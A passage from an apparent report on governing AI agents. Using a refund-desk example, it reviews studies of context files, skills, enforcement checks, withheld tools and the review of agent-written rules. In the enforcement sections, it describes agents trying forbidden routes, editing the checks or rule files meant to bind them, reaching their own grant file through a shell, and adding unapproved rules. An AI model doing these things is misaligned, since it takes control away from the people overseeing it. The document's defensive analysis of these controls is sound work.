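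At the refund desk, the instruction "keep refund costs down" resembles the dial. Few managers would write "tell customers with valid claims that they have missed the deadline", but some might accept the savings if the agent did this on its own. A human clerk might refuse to act on such a hint. The shop should therefore have a person decide how to trade cost against fairness and write the decision down, along with specific prohibitions such as never misstating a deadline. The researchers likewise advise against interfaces that let people claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions.

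The experiments don't show that every vague standard leads to dishonesty. Participants acted alone, kept the money and had nobody reviewing their instructions, whereas several people may have to approve a company's policy. Many standards are vague because nobody has made up their mind. But an outsider reading "keep refund costs down" can't tell whether the people who wrote it were undecided or deliberately evasive, and the agent receives the same instruction either way.

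### Redrawing the division in stages

One objection is that people can't settle their standards in advance, because they find out what they want by seeing results. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI worked this way. A shop might discover only after a month that it wants to be lenient with customers whose parcels arrived late. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty for subjective tasks such as designing a logo, which usually need repeated feedback from a person. Their method of splitting a task until every part can be checked doesn't help there, because passing a series of small tests doesn't make a logo compelling.

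The division of decisions between people and the agent has to be explicit at any given time, but it can change. The World Economic Forum recommends starting with narrow permissions and defining "promotion gates", which state the evidence an agent must produce before it gets more authority. In the insurance example from Stack Overflow, if legitimate exceptions keep arriving, someone should change the written limit and issue a new version rather than leave the underwriter to keep overriding the block.

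At the refund desk, the agent might spend its first month recommending decisions while staff make all the payments. The shop can then widen the agent's authority as evidence comes in. If staff check 300 randomly chosen recommendations and find no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This uses the rule of thumb that, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of cases checked. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

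A busy desk could collect 300 cases in weeks. But if the shop suspects fraud in only three accounts a month, it would need more than eight years to check that many, so a person will probably keep that decision. Changes to the system can also make old evidence unreliable. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an agent's certificate after a change to its model, tools or surroundings. A shop that replaces its model should likewise repeat at least some of its checks.

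Working in stages answers the objection for refunds, where the same decisions recur and staff can recognise an error when they look for one. It works less well for a logo or the first sketch of a new product, where each result changes what the person wants next. In those cases, the person should probably stay involved as what Feng calls a collaborator, and write down standards only once their preferences have settled. Prohibitions can come earlier. From the first day, the shop can forbid the agent to lie to customers, even though it may not yet know how generous it wants to be with late parcels.

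## Writing the standards, and whether a person or a model should write them

Once the refund shop has decided what its agent may do, someone has to write the decisions down in a form the agent can use. It helps to store different kinds of standard separately rather than in one long document, because a fact about a supplier goes out of date faster than a ban on lying to customers, and different people should be able to change each.

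### Facts, rules and procedures

Guan and colleagues divide the entries in their rule store into three "tracks": knowledge, behaviours and skills. Knowledge covers facts about the project and the patterns its design follows. Behaviours are constraints, and the agent has to check its plan against them before it acts. Skills are workflows that someone has already validated, so the agent can repeat them. At the refund desk, the tracks might contain entries like these:

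| Track | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts the agent needs | The supplier of the blue vases shipped a faulty batch in October |
| Behaviour | What the agent must or must not do | Never tell a customer that a deadline has passed when it has not |
| Skill | The steps of a recurring job | How to match a returned parcel to its order in the warehouse records |

Each entry has a short record and a longer document that explains the entry in ordinary prose. The record is in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. It gives the entry's type, title, place in the hierarchy, brief description and document location. The agent can search the descriptions and open only the documents it needs. One record from the COVID-19 project is titled "Preventing Visual Misinformation in Pandemic Mapping" and belongs to a group on bias and ethics.

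Written out in full, the shop's rule on photos of damaged goods could read:

```
Rule: paying for damage shown in a photo
Type: behaviour
Applies to: the skill "assess a damage claim"

You may pay a claim based on a photo if it is for £100 or less and today's payments on photos stay below £2,000. Otherwise, neither pay nor refuse the claim. Send it to the claims team with the photo and your recommendation.

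Reason: we can rarely recover a payment, and a photo is weak evidence.
Approved by: customer service manager, 1 December 2026
```

Anyone who reads the payment records can tell whether the agent followed this rule. The rule also covers what the agent should do when it isn't allowed to pay. Without that part, the agent might refuse the claim, a decision the shop reserved for a person. The reason given in the rule mainly helps whoever revises it later, since the limit should change if photos become better or worse evidence.

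A model can collect many facts and procedures by reading a project's files, as the one at FutureShorelines did. The £100 limit is harder to delegate because it reflects how much risk the shop will accept, and someone has to decide that before a model can find it in a file.

### Long files and short indexes

Most software projects keep their standards in a single context file with no such divisions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) examined 12 Python projects whose developers had committed such a file. The files averaged about 640 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. Eight included an overview of the code, and four of those went through the directories one by one. Context files typically also list commands and style rules, as the sample AGENTS.md does.

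*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports that the context file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. This warning is more useful than a list of directories, because an agent can list the directories itself in a second but could hardly learn how slow the tests are without running them.

The OpenAI engineers who built a product with Codex began with one large AGENTS.md file, and Lopopolo gives four reasons why it failed. It took up room in the context window that the agent needed for the task and the code. It marked so much as important that nothing stood out. It filled up with outdated rules that nobody removed. Because it was a single block of text, a program could not easily check which parts were current or who maintained them.

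Codex now starts with an AGENTS.md of roughly 100 lines, which serves as a table of contents for a folder of documents on subjects such as security, reliability, product requirements and past design decisions. The folder also holds plans for current work and a list of known shortcomings in the code. Programs check the links between the documents, and an agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

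The engineers also had to put more of their own knowledge into the repository. If they settled a design question in a chat, Codex could not take the decision into account until someone added it to the repository.

Lopopolo's diagnosis is plausible, but he reports no measurements of the agent's work before and after the change. Khatri's experiment, described below, comes closer to testing it.

### Whether context files improve the work

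Gloaguen and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way, from 138 past changes to the 12 projects. Many of the original requests were vague, so a model rewrote each one as a precise task description. A model also wrote tests for the finished code, and the researchers checked both the descriptions and the tests. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark based on popular projects without context files.

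The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with two sizes of GPT-5 model, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file generated by its own model. For the 138 newer tasks, each agent also made one attempt with the developers' context file.

| Comparison | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file against none, 300 older tasks | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
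| Generated file against none, 138 newer tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, 138 newer tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file, 138 newer tasks | +4.4 points | 0.038 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of file had no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

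The 4.4 points in the last row are the difference between +2.4 and −2. Gloaguen and colleagues state the gap as 7%, which does not match the two averages they report. The figures would agree if 7% were a relative improvement and the agents solved about 63% of the tasks with generated files. Otherwise, 4.4 points is the safer figure.

Even the smaller gap is weak evidence that people write better context files than models do. With four comparisons, a low p-value is more likely to occur by chance. A common correction would divide the threshold by four, lowering it to 0.0125, and 0.038 is above that. Stronger models did not consistently write better files either. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 wrote the files for the two weaker models, success rose by 2% on the older tasks and fell by 3% on the newer ones.

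The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on the older set and 23% on the newer one, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

The context files changed how the agents worked. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. With a context file they also ran more tests, searched more of the code and reasoned more, which explains the extra cost. The overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. One model searched for the context file and reread it, although its text was already in the context window.

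These results don't show that written standards are useless, because the study counted an agent as successful if its code passed the tests, and a rule about single quotes can't help code pass tests. The rewritten task descriptions were also unusually complete, which left less for a context file to add. The study does show that agents follow specific instructions, which is the main thing a builder needs from a house rule. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated context files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements the agent would not find elsewhere in the project.

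The finding about overviews is not necessarily evidence against OpenAI's short index. The overviews described code, which the agents could explore for themselves, while the index points to decisions and requirements, many of which an agent could not reconstruct from the code.

### Two follow-ups in July and October 2026

Khatri's experiment compared three ways of supplying the information, using 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code and Codex worked with no context file, with the whole file in every prompt, or with topic files they could open when needed. The last arrangement resembles OpenAI's index. The agents attempted nearly every combination three times, which produced 288 scored runs.

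| Information supplied | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness, but the experiment could have missed a large one. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and a reliable test for a 10-point difference would need 120 to 200 tasks. For two of the projects, the topic files also contained at least ten times as much text as the context file, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting up a file.

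The failures are more informative than the averages. In the cases that came closest to passing, the agents had usually chosen a poor design or connected parts of the program incorrectly, and a page of facts about the project would not have helped. The warning about opshin's slow tests did seem to change how Claude worked. With the context file, Claude ran the full test set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner, but this was on only five tasks and could be due to chance.

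Khatri also suggests that earlier studies of context files disagreed because each tested a different family of agents. That explanation relies on Khatri's mistaken description of Gloaguen's study as one of Claude agents, when three of its four models came from other companies.

In the October study, *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) examined which kinds of instruction help. They had two models rebuild five very small Python libraries using only a context file. The files covered every combination of five subjects, such as an overview, a description of the main functions and the steps for rebuilding the library. This produced 31 kinds of file and 310 rebuilt libraries.

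GPT-5.4 produced libraries that passed all the original tests about 13% of the time, and the smaller Gemma 4 never did. With GPT-5.4, files that included the rebuilding steps did best, at 16.25%, followed by those with advice on testing, at 12.5%. Each figure covers 80 libraries, so the difference is three libraries. The researchers ran each combination once and had no condition without a file, so the study cannot show whether context files help at all. The results do fit the view that a longer file is not necessarily better, because the most successful files covered one to three of the five subjects.

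### Skills that people wrote

The evidence for skills is much more favourable. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and cybersecurity. Each task comes with a test that gives a definite pass or fail, and with one or more skills that people selected or wrote. In the latest version, the researchers tried 18 combinations of model and harness with and without these skills. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

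Task type probably explains much of the difference between the results for skills and for context files. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have already learned much from public code. The skills that helped most supplied details an agent would struggle to guess, such as the quirks of an official data source or the exact format a test requires.

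The average gain is probably higher than an ordinary skill would bring, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks if skills made no measurable difference to the results. The benchmark also didn't test agents given as much irrelevant text as the skills contained, so some of the gain might come from having more text.

Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Typically, the skill called for an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or for a tool that the agent could not repair when it failed. Li and colleagues suggest that a skill should include the conditions under which its method does not apply, along with a simpler alternative. In the refund shop, a procedure for examining photos of damage should include an instruction to skip the examination when the warehouse already has the broken item.

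Length mattered too. Tasks with the longest skill documents gained 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium-length ones. This is weak evidence, because only five tasks were in the longest group and difficult tasks may tend to have longer documents, but it is consistent with OpenAI's experience with its large AGENTS.md.

### Skills that agents write in one attempt

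Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and looked through its files, with instructions to write a reusable skill and not to solve the task. It had no test results to learn from. In a new session, an agent then attempted the task with that skill.

The pass rate fell below the rate with no skill in all three combinations tested. It dropped by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills written by people raised the rate by 18 to 25 points in the same combinations.

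The drop had causes other than poor writing. The researchers read 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI, and the agent never opened the skill in ten of them. They chose these runs because the results were extreme, so the proportion may be lower overall. The unopened skills also leave part of the drop unexplained, since a file that an agent never opens should not change the agent's pass rate. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skill and worked on the task in the same trial, and writing the skill sometimes left too little time for the task.

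When agents did use their own skills, they could be confidently wrong. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its skill included a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script to convert them, so the answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill for the task included a warning against this assumption. But ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading. The task had left the units open and the agent had guessed, but only the people who controlled the test could settle the question.

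The most striking success is no more encouraging, because the skill behind it would have little value for other tasks. On a task about fixing a web page whose contents jumped around, the agent passed every time with its own skill and never with the human-written one. But it had written its skill in the same environment as the task, and the skill listed the exact components at fault and the elements that the test would check.

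### Revising a skill against test results

The results change when a model can try out what it has written. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a skill and other agents use it. First, four agents attempt a practice task in different ways. The writing agent compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, and turns the differences into a skill. Four new agents then attempt the task with the skill, and the writer corrects whatever misled them. A separate session checks each version for signs that it only fits the practice task.

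On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, this raised the pass rate to 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two, compared with 43.6% for human-written skills. The results were closer task by task, with model-written skills doing better on 24 tasks, worse on 21 and equally well on 38.

Watching other agents use the skill reveals faults that its writer would miss. For a task about planning household actions, the first version contained the right instructions, but its description did not prompt the agents to open it, and every attempt failed. The writer changed only the description, and all five attempts then passed.

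*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) went further by letting the agent improve its own method of revision. The method is itself a skill that explains how to diagnose a failure, propose a change and choose between versions. The agent applied the method to several practice problems, then rewrote it based on how much the resulting skills improved.

The original method accepted 83% of revisions that scored no better than the previous version. One of the changes was to accept such a revision only if the agent made progress on the particular failure that the revision was supposed to fix, and the new method accepted 54%. Skills produced with the original method had a pass rate of 55.9%, compared with 60.7% for the improved method and 56.4% for human-written skills.

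The three studies used different models, so their figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study, model and harness | No skill | Written by people | Written once by the agent | Revised against results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% | not tested |
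| Zhang and colleagues, Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 29.9% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 56.9% |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 45.5% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 54.5% (SkillEvolver), 60.7% (Skill∞) |

Skills written in one attempt bring little or no benefit anywhere in the table. They fall well below the no-skill rate in the first three rows and come close to it in the last two, so how much harm they do seems to depend on the set-up.

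The advantage of revised skills over human-written ones is less certain. SkillEvolver scored 13 points higher than human-written skills in Zhang's study but two points lower in Tao's. Skill∞ also led human-written skills when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% against 61.2%) and the harness (56.9% against 53.3%), so its lead is unlikely to be specific to one set-up. But in the main comparison, most of the lead came from five mathematics tasks, where Skill∞ scored 92% and human-written skills 40%, and on the other 78 tasks it was just over one point.

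Human skills stayed 10 to 17 points ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Specialists in these fields may know things that repeated failure does not reveal, because a failed test shows that an answer is wrong but not always which professional convention would have made it right.

### Why feedback makes the difference

The simplest explanation for the better results is that the successful agents had a verifier. A failed test can expose errors in what the model has learned, whereas an agent that writes a skill in one attempt just records what the model has learned, so the skill adds little for another copy of the same model.

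Revision alone does not seem to be enough. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Anthropic's skill-creator in which models replaced the people who would normally comment on a draft. Like SkillEvolver, it had two rounds to revise its skills and used the same practice tasks. But one model designed the assessment and another graded the results, while SkillEvolver relied on whether the work passed the task's own tests. The skill-creator version reached 33.9%, only four points above the rate with no skill. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the source of the feedback may not account for the whole gap between them.

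*FreeEvolve* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback by comparing two versions of a skill for improving other skills. A model produced one by rewriting the original skill without seeing any results, and an agent developed the other from the results of completed runs. The version based on results did better in every environment and improved on the original by 6.9 points on average.

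In an example from Tao and colleagues, the task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, plus a combined file for each group of parts. With the starting skill, which contained only general advice, every attempt at the test task failed. In practice, the agent exported all 60 individual parts correctly, but one combined file was badly out of shape. The agent traced the fault to two errors, one in deciding which group a part belongs to and one in converting its position.

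The agent then wrote a script for the export and added two rules to the skill. The first is that each part belongs to the nearest named group above it, and the second is that every part needs its full position in the scene before the agent combines it with others. The agent also wrote down in advance that another misshapen file would prove the change wrong. With the revised skill, all five attempts at the test task passed.

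### How closely the practice resembled the test

The agent in that example learned the rule about groups from the reference solution to its practice task. Tao and colleagues had instructed it to read the practice tasks' tests, and their solutions where needed. This matters because the practice tasks closely resemble the test tasks. Tao and colleagues used the practice set released with SkillEvolver, which contains a generated variant of each test task. Each variant has the same structure and form of output as the original, but new data and file names and sometimes a different subject.

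The skills therefore had to work on new data, so copying an answer would not have helped. But the people who wrote the comparison skills had no such practice. They worked independently of the benchmark, from public sources or earlier experience, and reviewers rejected any skill that contained file names or answers from a particular task. A person who could watch agents fail on a near-copy of the test might also have written a better skill. Neither study tested this, so the results are better evidence about the value of practice than about whether models are better writers than people.

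For some work, the practice cases can closely resemble the real ones. Next month's refund claims will look much like last month's, so the shop could let an agent practise on old ones. But practice cases may differ from the real ones in a way that nobody has noticed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, SkillEvolver practised on a medical intake form and then had to complete a court form. It had learned to leave a field blank if the case description did not mention it. That was right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that the applicant must mark "no". The agent had passed all four attempts without a skill, but failed all five with it. A second round of practice on the medical form only made the wrong rule more prominent.

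### Who decides whether a standard is good

In Skill∞, models wrote the skills, reviewed them and chose between versions. They could also rewrite the review procedure, as long as a reviewer confirmed that its essential parts were still there. But Tao and colleagues gave the models no control over the scoring, to rule out gains from tampering with it.

People still decided what counted as good work, because the benchmark's contributors had defined the tasks and the tests. The result strongly supports letting models write more of the text, but not letting them decide what the text should achieve, which the experiment never let them do. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the result also applies only where a reliable verifier exists.

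The refund desk has a verifier for some of its standards. Suppose experienced staff have decided 200 claims with photos of damage. An agent could draft a skill for assessing such claims and revise it until its recommendations matched 100 of those decisions. The shop could then test the skill on the other 100. But if the staff had been too suspicious of certain customers, the agent would learn to be too suspicious of them as well, so someone has to check that the old decisions are worth imitating before they become the standard.

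If the shop has never had a policy on late parcels, the owner has to decide how generous to be, because past records can't settle it. A model can then put the decision into clear wording. It would also be sensible to start the agent's practice from what experienced staff have already written down. SkillEvolver and Skill∞ both began without specialist guidance, and human skills stayed ahead in some fields, which suggests that such guidance would have helped.

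A person should still read the finished skill before the agent uses it. Tao and colleagues recommend this because a skill can include scripts that the agent runs with its own tool access, and the agent may load the skill without asking anyone. SkillEvolver produced and tested a skill for about $4 per task. At that price, paying a manager to read a skill will often cost more than writing it did, so a shop that wants to keep authority over its standards has to budget for the reading.

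## Making the standards binding and controlling changes to them

Approving a standard does not make an agent follow it. The refund shop's manager may sign the rule on photos of damage, but the agent could still refund £140 on the basis of a blurred one because it has lost track of the rule. If the agent can edit the rule files, it might change the rule's £100 to £150 while tidying up the wording. The shop needs a way to enforce the rule and to control who can change it.

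### Five means of enforcement

The table runs from the weakest means to the strongest, using the £100 limit on photo claims as the example.

| Means | At the refund desk | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | The agent's instructions include the limit | The agent overlooks it |
| A rule fetched at each step | The harness adds the limit to the prompt whenever the agent opens a damage claim | The agent has just read the rule and still breaks it |
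| An automated check | The payment program rejects photo payments above £100 | The agent records the claim as a return, or edits the check |
| A withheld tool | The agent can recommend photo payments but has no tool for making them | Staff accept a bad recommendation |
| Write-protected rules | The limit and the check sit where the agent cannot change them | A person approves a bad change |

Write protection differs from the other four in that it stops the agent from changing a rule, but the agent can still ignore written instructions in a locked file. It comes last because an agent that can edit the check or the list of tools can undo the protection they give.

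### Rules that reach the agent as text

Anthropic's warning that a context file is not enforced configuration doesn't establish how often agents obey one. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 changes that agents made while those versions were in effect. Of the 14,902 instructions they extracted, only 6,552 were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the finished files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because a linter searches code for errors and style violations, and the code can look the same whether or not the agent ran it.

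Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply between those that agents followed consistently and those they never followed. The split is partly due to small samples, since at least half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer. About a quarter applied to only one change, so they could score only 0% or 100%. An agent can also comply by accident, such as by copying the style of the existing code. Still, a builder cannot assume that a particular rule works just because most rules do. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a context file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed.

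Fetching rules at each step addresses one cause of failure. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of architectural rules in context files, cites a finding by McMillan that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on. The framework of Guan and colleagues builds a new prompt for each step from the rules that apply to it. In one experiment, when the agent reached the user interface, the prompt included a rule against renaming the identifiers of page elements. Over five trials the agent still broke some rules, but it averaged 1.66 out of 2 for following them, compared with 1.30 when it had one long prompt with all the background and rules at every step.

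### Checks that reject the work

An automated check does not depend on the agent's attention. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave agents small software projects that offered a forbidden way to finish the task. In some, the permitted service refused a request while an old route marked "do not use" was still open. A filter that used no model blocked and logged forbidden requests. In 90 steps behind the filter, agents tried to break the limits five times, three without a rules file and two with one. The filter blocked every forbidden request. In runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times out of 45.

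The filter clearly worked, but the experiment can't show whether the rules file made attempts rarer. Five attempts are too few, and because of an error in Dhuri's script, no agent faced these limits with the rules file but without the filter.

OpenAI's engineers used automated checks to protect the design of their product. They divided each part of the program into layers, from data types to the user interface, and allowed code to depend on other layers in one direction only. Linters and structural tests, which examine how the parts of a program connect, reject code that breaks this rule. Other linters check file size, names and the format of logs. The engineers left some choices to Codex. For example, it must check the form of incoming data where it enters the program, but it can choose which library to use.

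Lopopolo says the linters' error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. Codex therefore reads the rule just after breaking it, which is probably when the rule is most useful.

A check binds only if failing it has consequences. The OpenAI team kept few checks that block a merge, and it often dealt with unreliable tests by rerunning them later. Codex also wrote the linters and the settings of the system that runs them, and Lopopolo doesn't describe anything that prevents it from changing them. If nothing does, an agent whose file is too long could raise the limit instead of splitting the file.

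Writing a check for every rule takes work, even when an agent does it. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that generates checks from a project's instruction file. A model first rewrites each instruction as a statement that makes sense alone, and the tool then chooses how to check it. It checks rules about code by analysing the code, and rules about procedure by intercepting the agent's actions. A model still judges whether the work follows some of the rules about design. When someone edits the instruction file, the tool regenerates only the checks that the edit affects.

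Many instructions will be hard to handle this way. Voria and colleagues obtained working scripts for 4,123 instructions, or 28% of those they extracted. Their scripts checked only the results of the agents' work, so a tool that intercepts commands could cover more instructions, including "run the linter". Neither approach helps much with an instruction such as "keep the design simple".

### Tools and permissions the agent never receives

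If an agent doesn't have a tool, nobody needs to catch it misusing that tool. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug discovery system in which a supervising agent gives tasks to specialised workers. One worker searches the literature and another runs calculations. In "Strict Mode", which the system uses in production, code removes tools from each worker's list according to the worker's role. The worker that searches the literature therefore cannot start a resource-intensive docking simulation, which estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein, even if something it has just read persuades it to try.

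Mozi also has a Permissive Mode for debugging, which gives workers the full set of tools. Anyone who can switch modes can remove the restriction, so the switch needs as much protection as the tools. Cao and colleagues compare Mozi with other systems but not Strict Mode with Permissive Mode, so their results do not show how many errors the filtering prevents.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that both withholds tools from agents and protects the rules they work under. Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, such as the folders it may change and the web hosts it may contact. The harness offers the model only the tools that the agent's grant covers, and the agent cannot edit that grant. If an AGENTS.md file permits the agent to push code to the main branch but the grant does not, any attempt to push fails.

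Some procedures also need a person's approval. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a person can "bless" it. Blessing it stores a hash, a short code calculated from the exact contents of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. The harness runs the Makefile only while the hash matches, so if the agent changes even one character in any of these files, a person must bless the new version before it can run. Similarly, agents can edit their own copies of a shared role description, but only a person can publish changes to the shared version.

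The harness cannot check whether the person who approved a Makefile understood it. One kind of grant also includes an unrestricted shell, which can run any command, so an agent with that grant could access its own grant file. Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent improving the harness itself cannot build a change that breaks one of the harness's mathematically proved safety properties, but it can build one that rewrites the property. They therefore want someone other than that agent to control the specification and the evaluation criteria. The same arrangement would help with OpenAI's linters.

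Withholding tools also reduces what an agent can do. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. With a shell, the agent solved 41.7% of them within three attempts. With only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. Nobody had tuned L3M for performance, so the gap between L3M and Claude Code may have little to do with the restrictions. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is better evidence of how much the restrictions reduce performance, because it occurred within one harness.

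A firm can get part of this protection from ordinary tools. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, settings that an organisation manages centrally, including restrictions, override conflicting settings for a single session or in a project's own files.

### Whether the Dual-Helix rules are enforced

Guan and colleagues call ordinary prompts advisory and say their own framework "makes compliance mandatory". But they acknowledge that it "still operates via prompt injection at the foundation model level", by which they mean inserting text into the prompt, not the attack of the same name. The model therefore receives the mandatory rules in the same form as the advisory ones.

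In the published examples, the rule against colouring maps by raw case counts is a page of prose with a priority of "high". The priority is supposed to determine how strictly the rule applies, but in the prompt it is just more text for the model to read. The agent also checks its own plan against the rules, so if it misinterprets a rule while planning, it can repeat the error while checking.

Some parts of the framework are enforced more strictly. A program checks the format of new entries, and the skill for calculating infection rates includes a script that always leaves out areas with fewer than 50 residents, provided that the agent runs it. In the FutureShorelines project, a person could also reject the plan.

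The researchers already had stronger checks in the programs they wrote to score their experiment, which searched the finished code for a banned function and for the exact identifiers it had to preserve. If the framework had run those programs after each step and blocked the next step until the code passed, it would have enforced those rules much as OpenAI's linters do. As published, most of the behavioural rules belong in the second row of the table. Calling them "mandatory" overstates what they do, though they may well make the agent more reliable, as the scores suggest.

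### The five-step cycle

The framework also lets the agent add to the rule store as it works. At FutureShorelines, for example, the agent noticed that the old program delayed drawing charts in hidden parts of the page. A discovery like this goes through five steps:

1. Discovery: the agent notices the pattern while working.
2. Structuring: it writes the pattern up as an entry with a type and other details.
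3. Linking: it connects the entry to a category or concept already in the store.
4. Validation: a program checks the entry's format, and a person in the builder's role may review it.
5. Persistence: the system saves the entry, and later sessions can use it.

The format check would catch an entry with no parent category but not a well-formed rule that allows files of 5,000 lines, so the person has to judge the content.

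The store grew from 28 entries to 126 during the refactoring.

| Track | At the start | At the end | Added by the agent | Agent's share of the final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 15 | 80 | 65 | 81% |
| Skills | 8 | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Behaviours | 5 | 21 | 16 | 76% |
| Total | 28 | 126 | 98 | 78% |

The executor thus wrote 78% of the entries and 16 of the 21 behavioural rules, although it may not modify the "governance structure". The paper describes every rule, fact and workflow in the store as a governance artifact, so the prohibition would protect little if "structure" meant only the store's format. It must therefore concern who has authority over the entries, not who writes them. Whether a person really kept that authority depends entirely on the review.

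### What a review would have to involve

Guan and colleagues report that the review confirmed that the new entries "accurately captured project patterns without introducing redundancy or hallucinations". They do not report how many entries the reviewer changed or rejected, or how long the review took. They leave to future research the question of how people and AI should validate such entries.

Checking accuracy is enough for a recorded fact, but for each of the 16 behavioural rules the reviewer also had to decide whether it should bind future work. For example, an entry recording that the old program had map boundaries written into its logic would be accurate, but a rule telling the agent to continue that practice would defeat the purpose of the refactoring.

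The reviewer has to read the rule's full text as well as the short record, compare it with the existing rules, and check its priority and the list of skills it governs. A sensible rule linked to the wrong skill may never reach the agent when it matters. The review has to happen before the rule takes effect, and the reviewer must be able to reject the rule.

All of this is practical for 98 entries. At five minutes each, the review would take just over eight hours, compared with the 80 to 120 hours the researchers estimated for refactoring the program by hand. A reviewer with less time could sample the facts but read every behavioural rule.

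*AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that could change some of its own rules without getting approval first. The agent added 19 rules, and its human operator later removed 11 of them, typically after about eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies at once. Automatic checks could not have stopped any of the 11, because every rule was well formed. The figures come from one system and one operator, and a removed rule was not necessarily harmful, but any harm the rules did could typically build up for about a week before the operator removed them.

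Commercial tools also differ on whether approval must come first. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memories and skills only after someone approves them. Claude Code writes its memory directly and lets people inspect and edit it. Correcting memory afterward is fine for a note about where the tests are, because a mistake there is easy to fix. For a rule about paying customers, the shop should require approval first.

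### From review comments to rules at OpenAI

The rule about timeouts was typical of how OpenAI's engineers changed their standards. Lopopolo explains that review comments, refactorings and bugs users encountered also led to new documentation or tools, which Codex wrote. If the documentation isn't enough, the team has Codex turn the rule into an automated check.

A rule therefore starts as text and becomes a check only after the text has failed. This is an efficient way to decide which rules need a check, as long as the team can tolerate a few failures. Background agents then look for existing code that breaks the team's principles and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

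A minute may be enough for a small repair, but a new rule deserves longer because it affects every later change. A remark about one function may also be a poor basis for a general rule. Dhuri's rules file shows that a reasonable rule can do damage in the wrong place. It required agents to add idempotency keys, which help a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. It also required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not specify such keys.

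Three of the four agents followed the task. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri had not planned the conflict and ran each agent only once per project, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But whoever adds a rule should look for conflicts first, because otherwise the model will resolve them, and different models may do so differently.

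### An amendment procedure

*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit the refund desk. An expert reviews an agent's output and explains in ordinary language what should change. A model drafts a rule, tests whether it covers the intended cases and narrows it if it also affects other cases. The system checks for conflicts with existing rules and saves the new one only after the expert approves it. Some rules may also need a senior manager's approval.

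Suppose the refund agent proposes raising the limit on photo claims to £150. The shop could record the amendment like this:

| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
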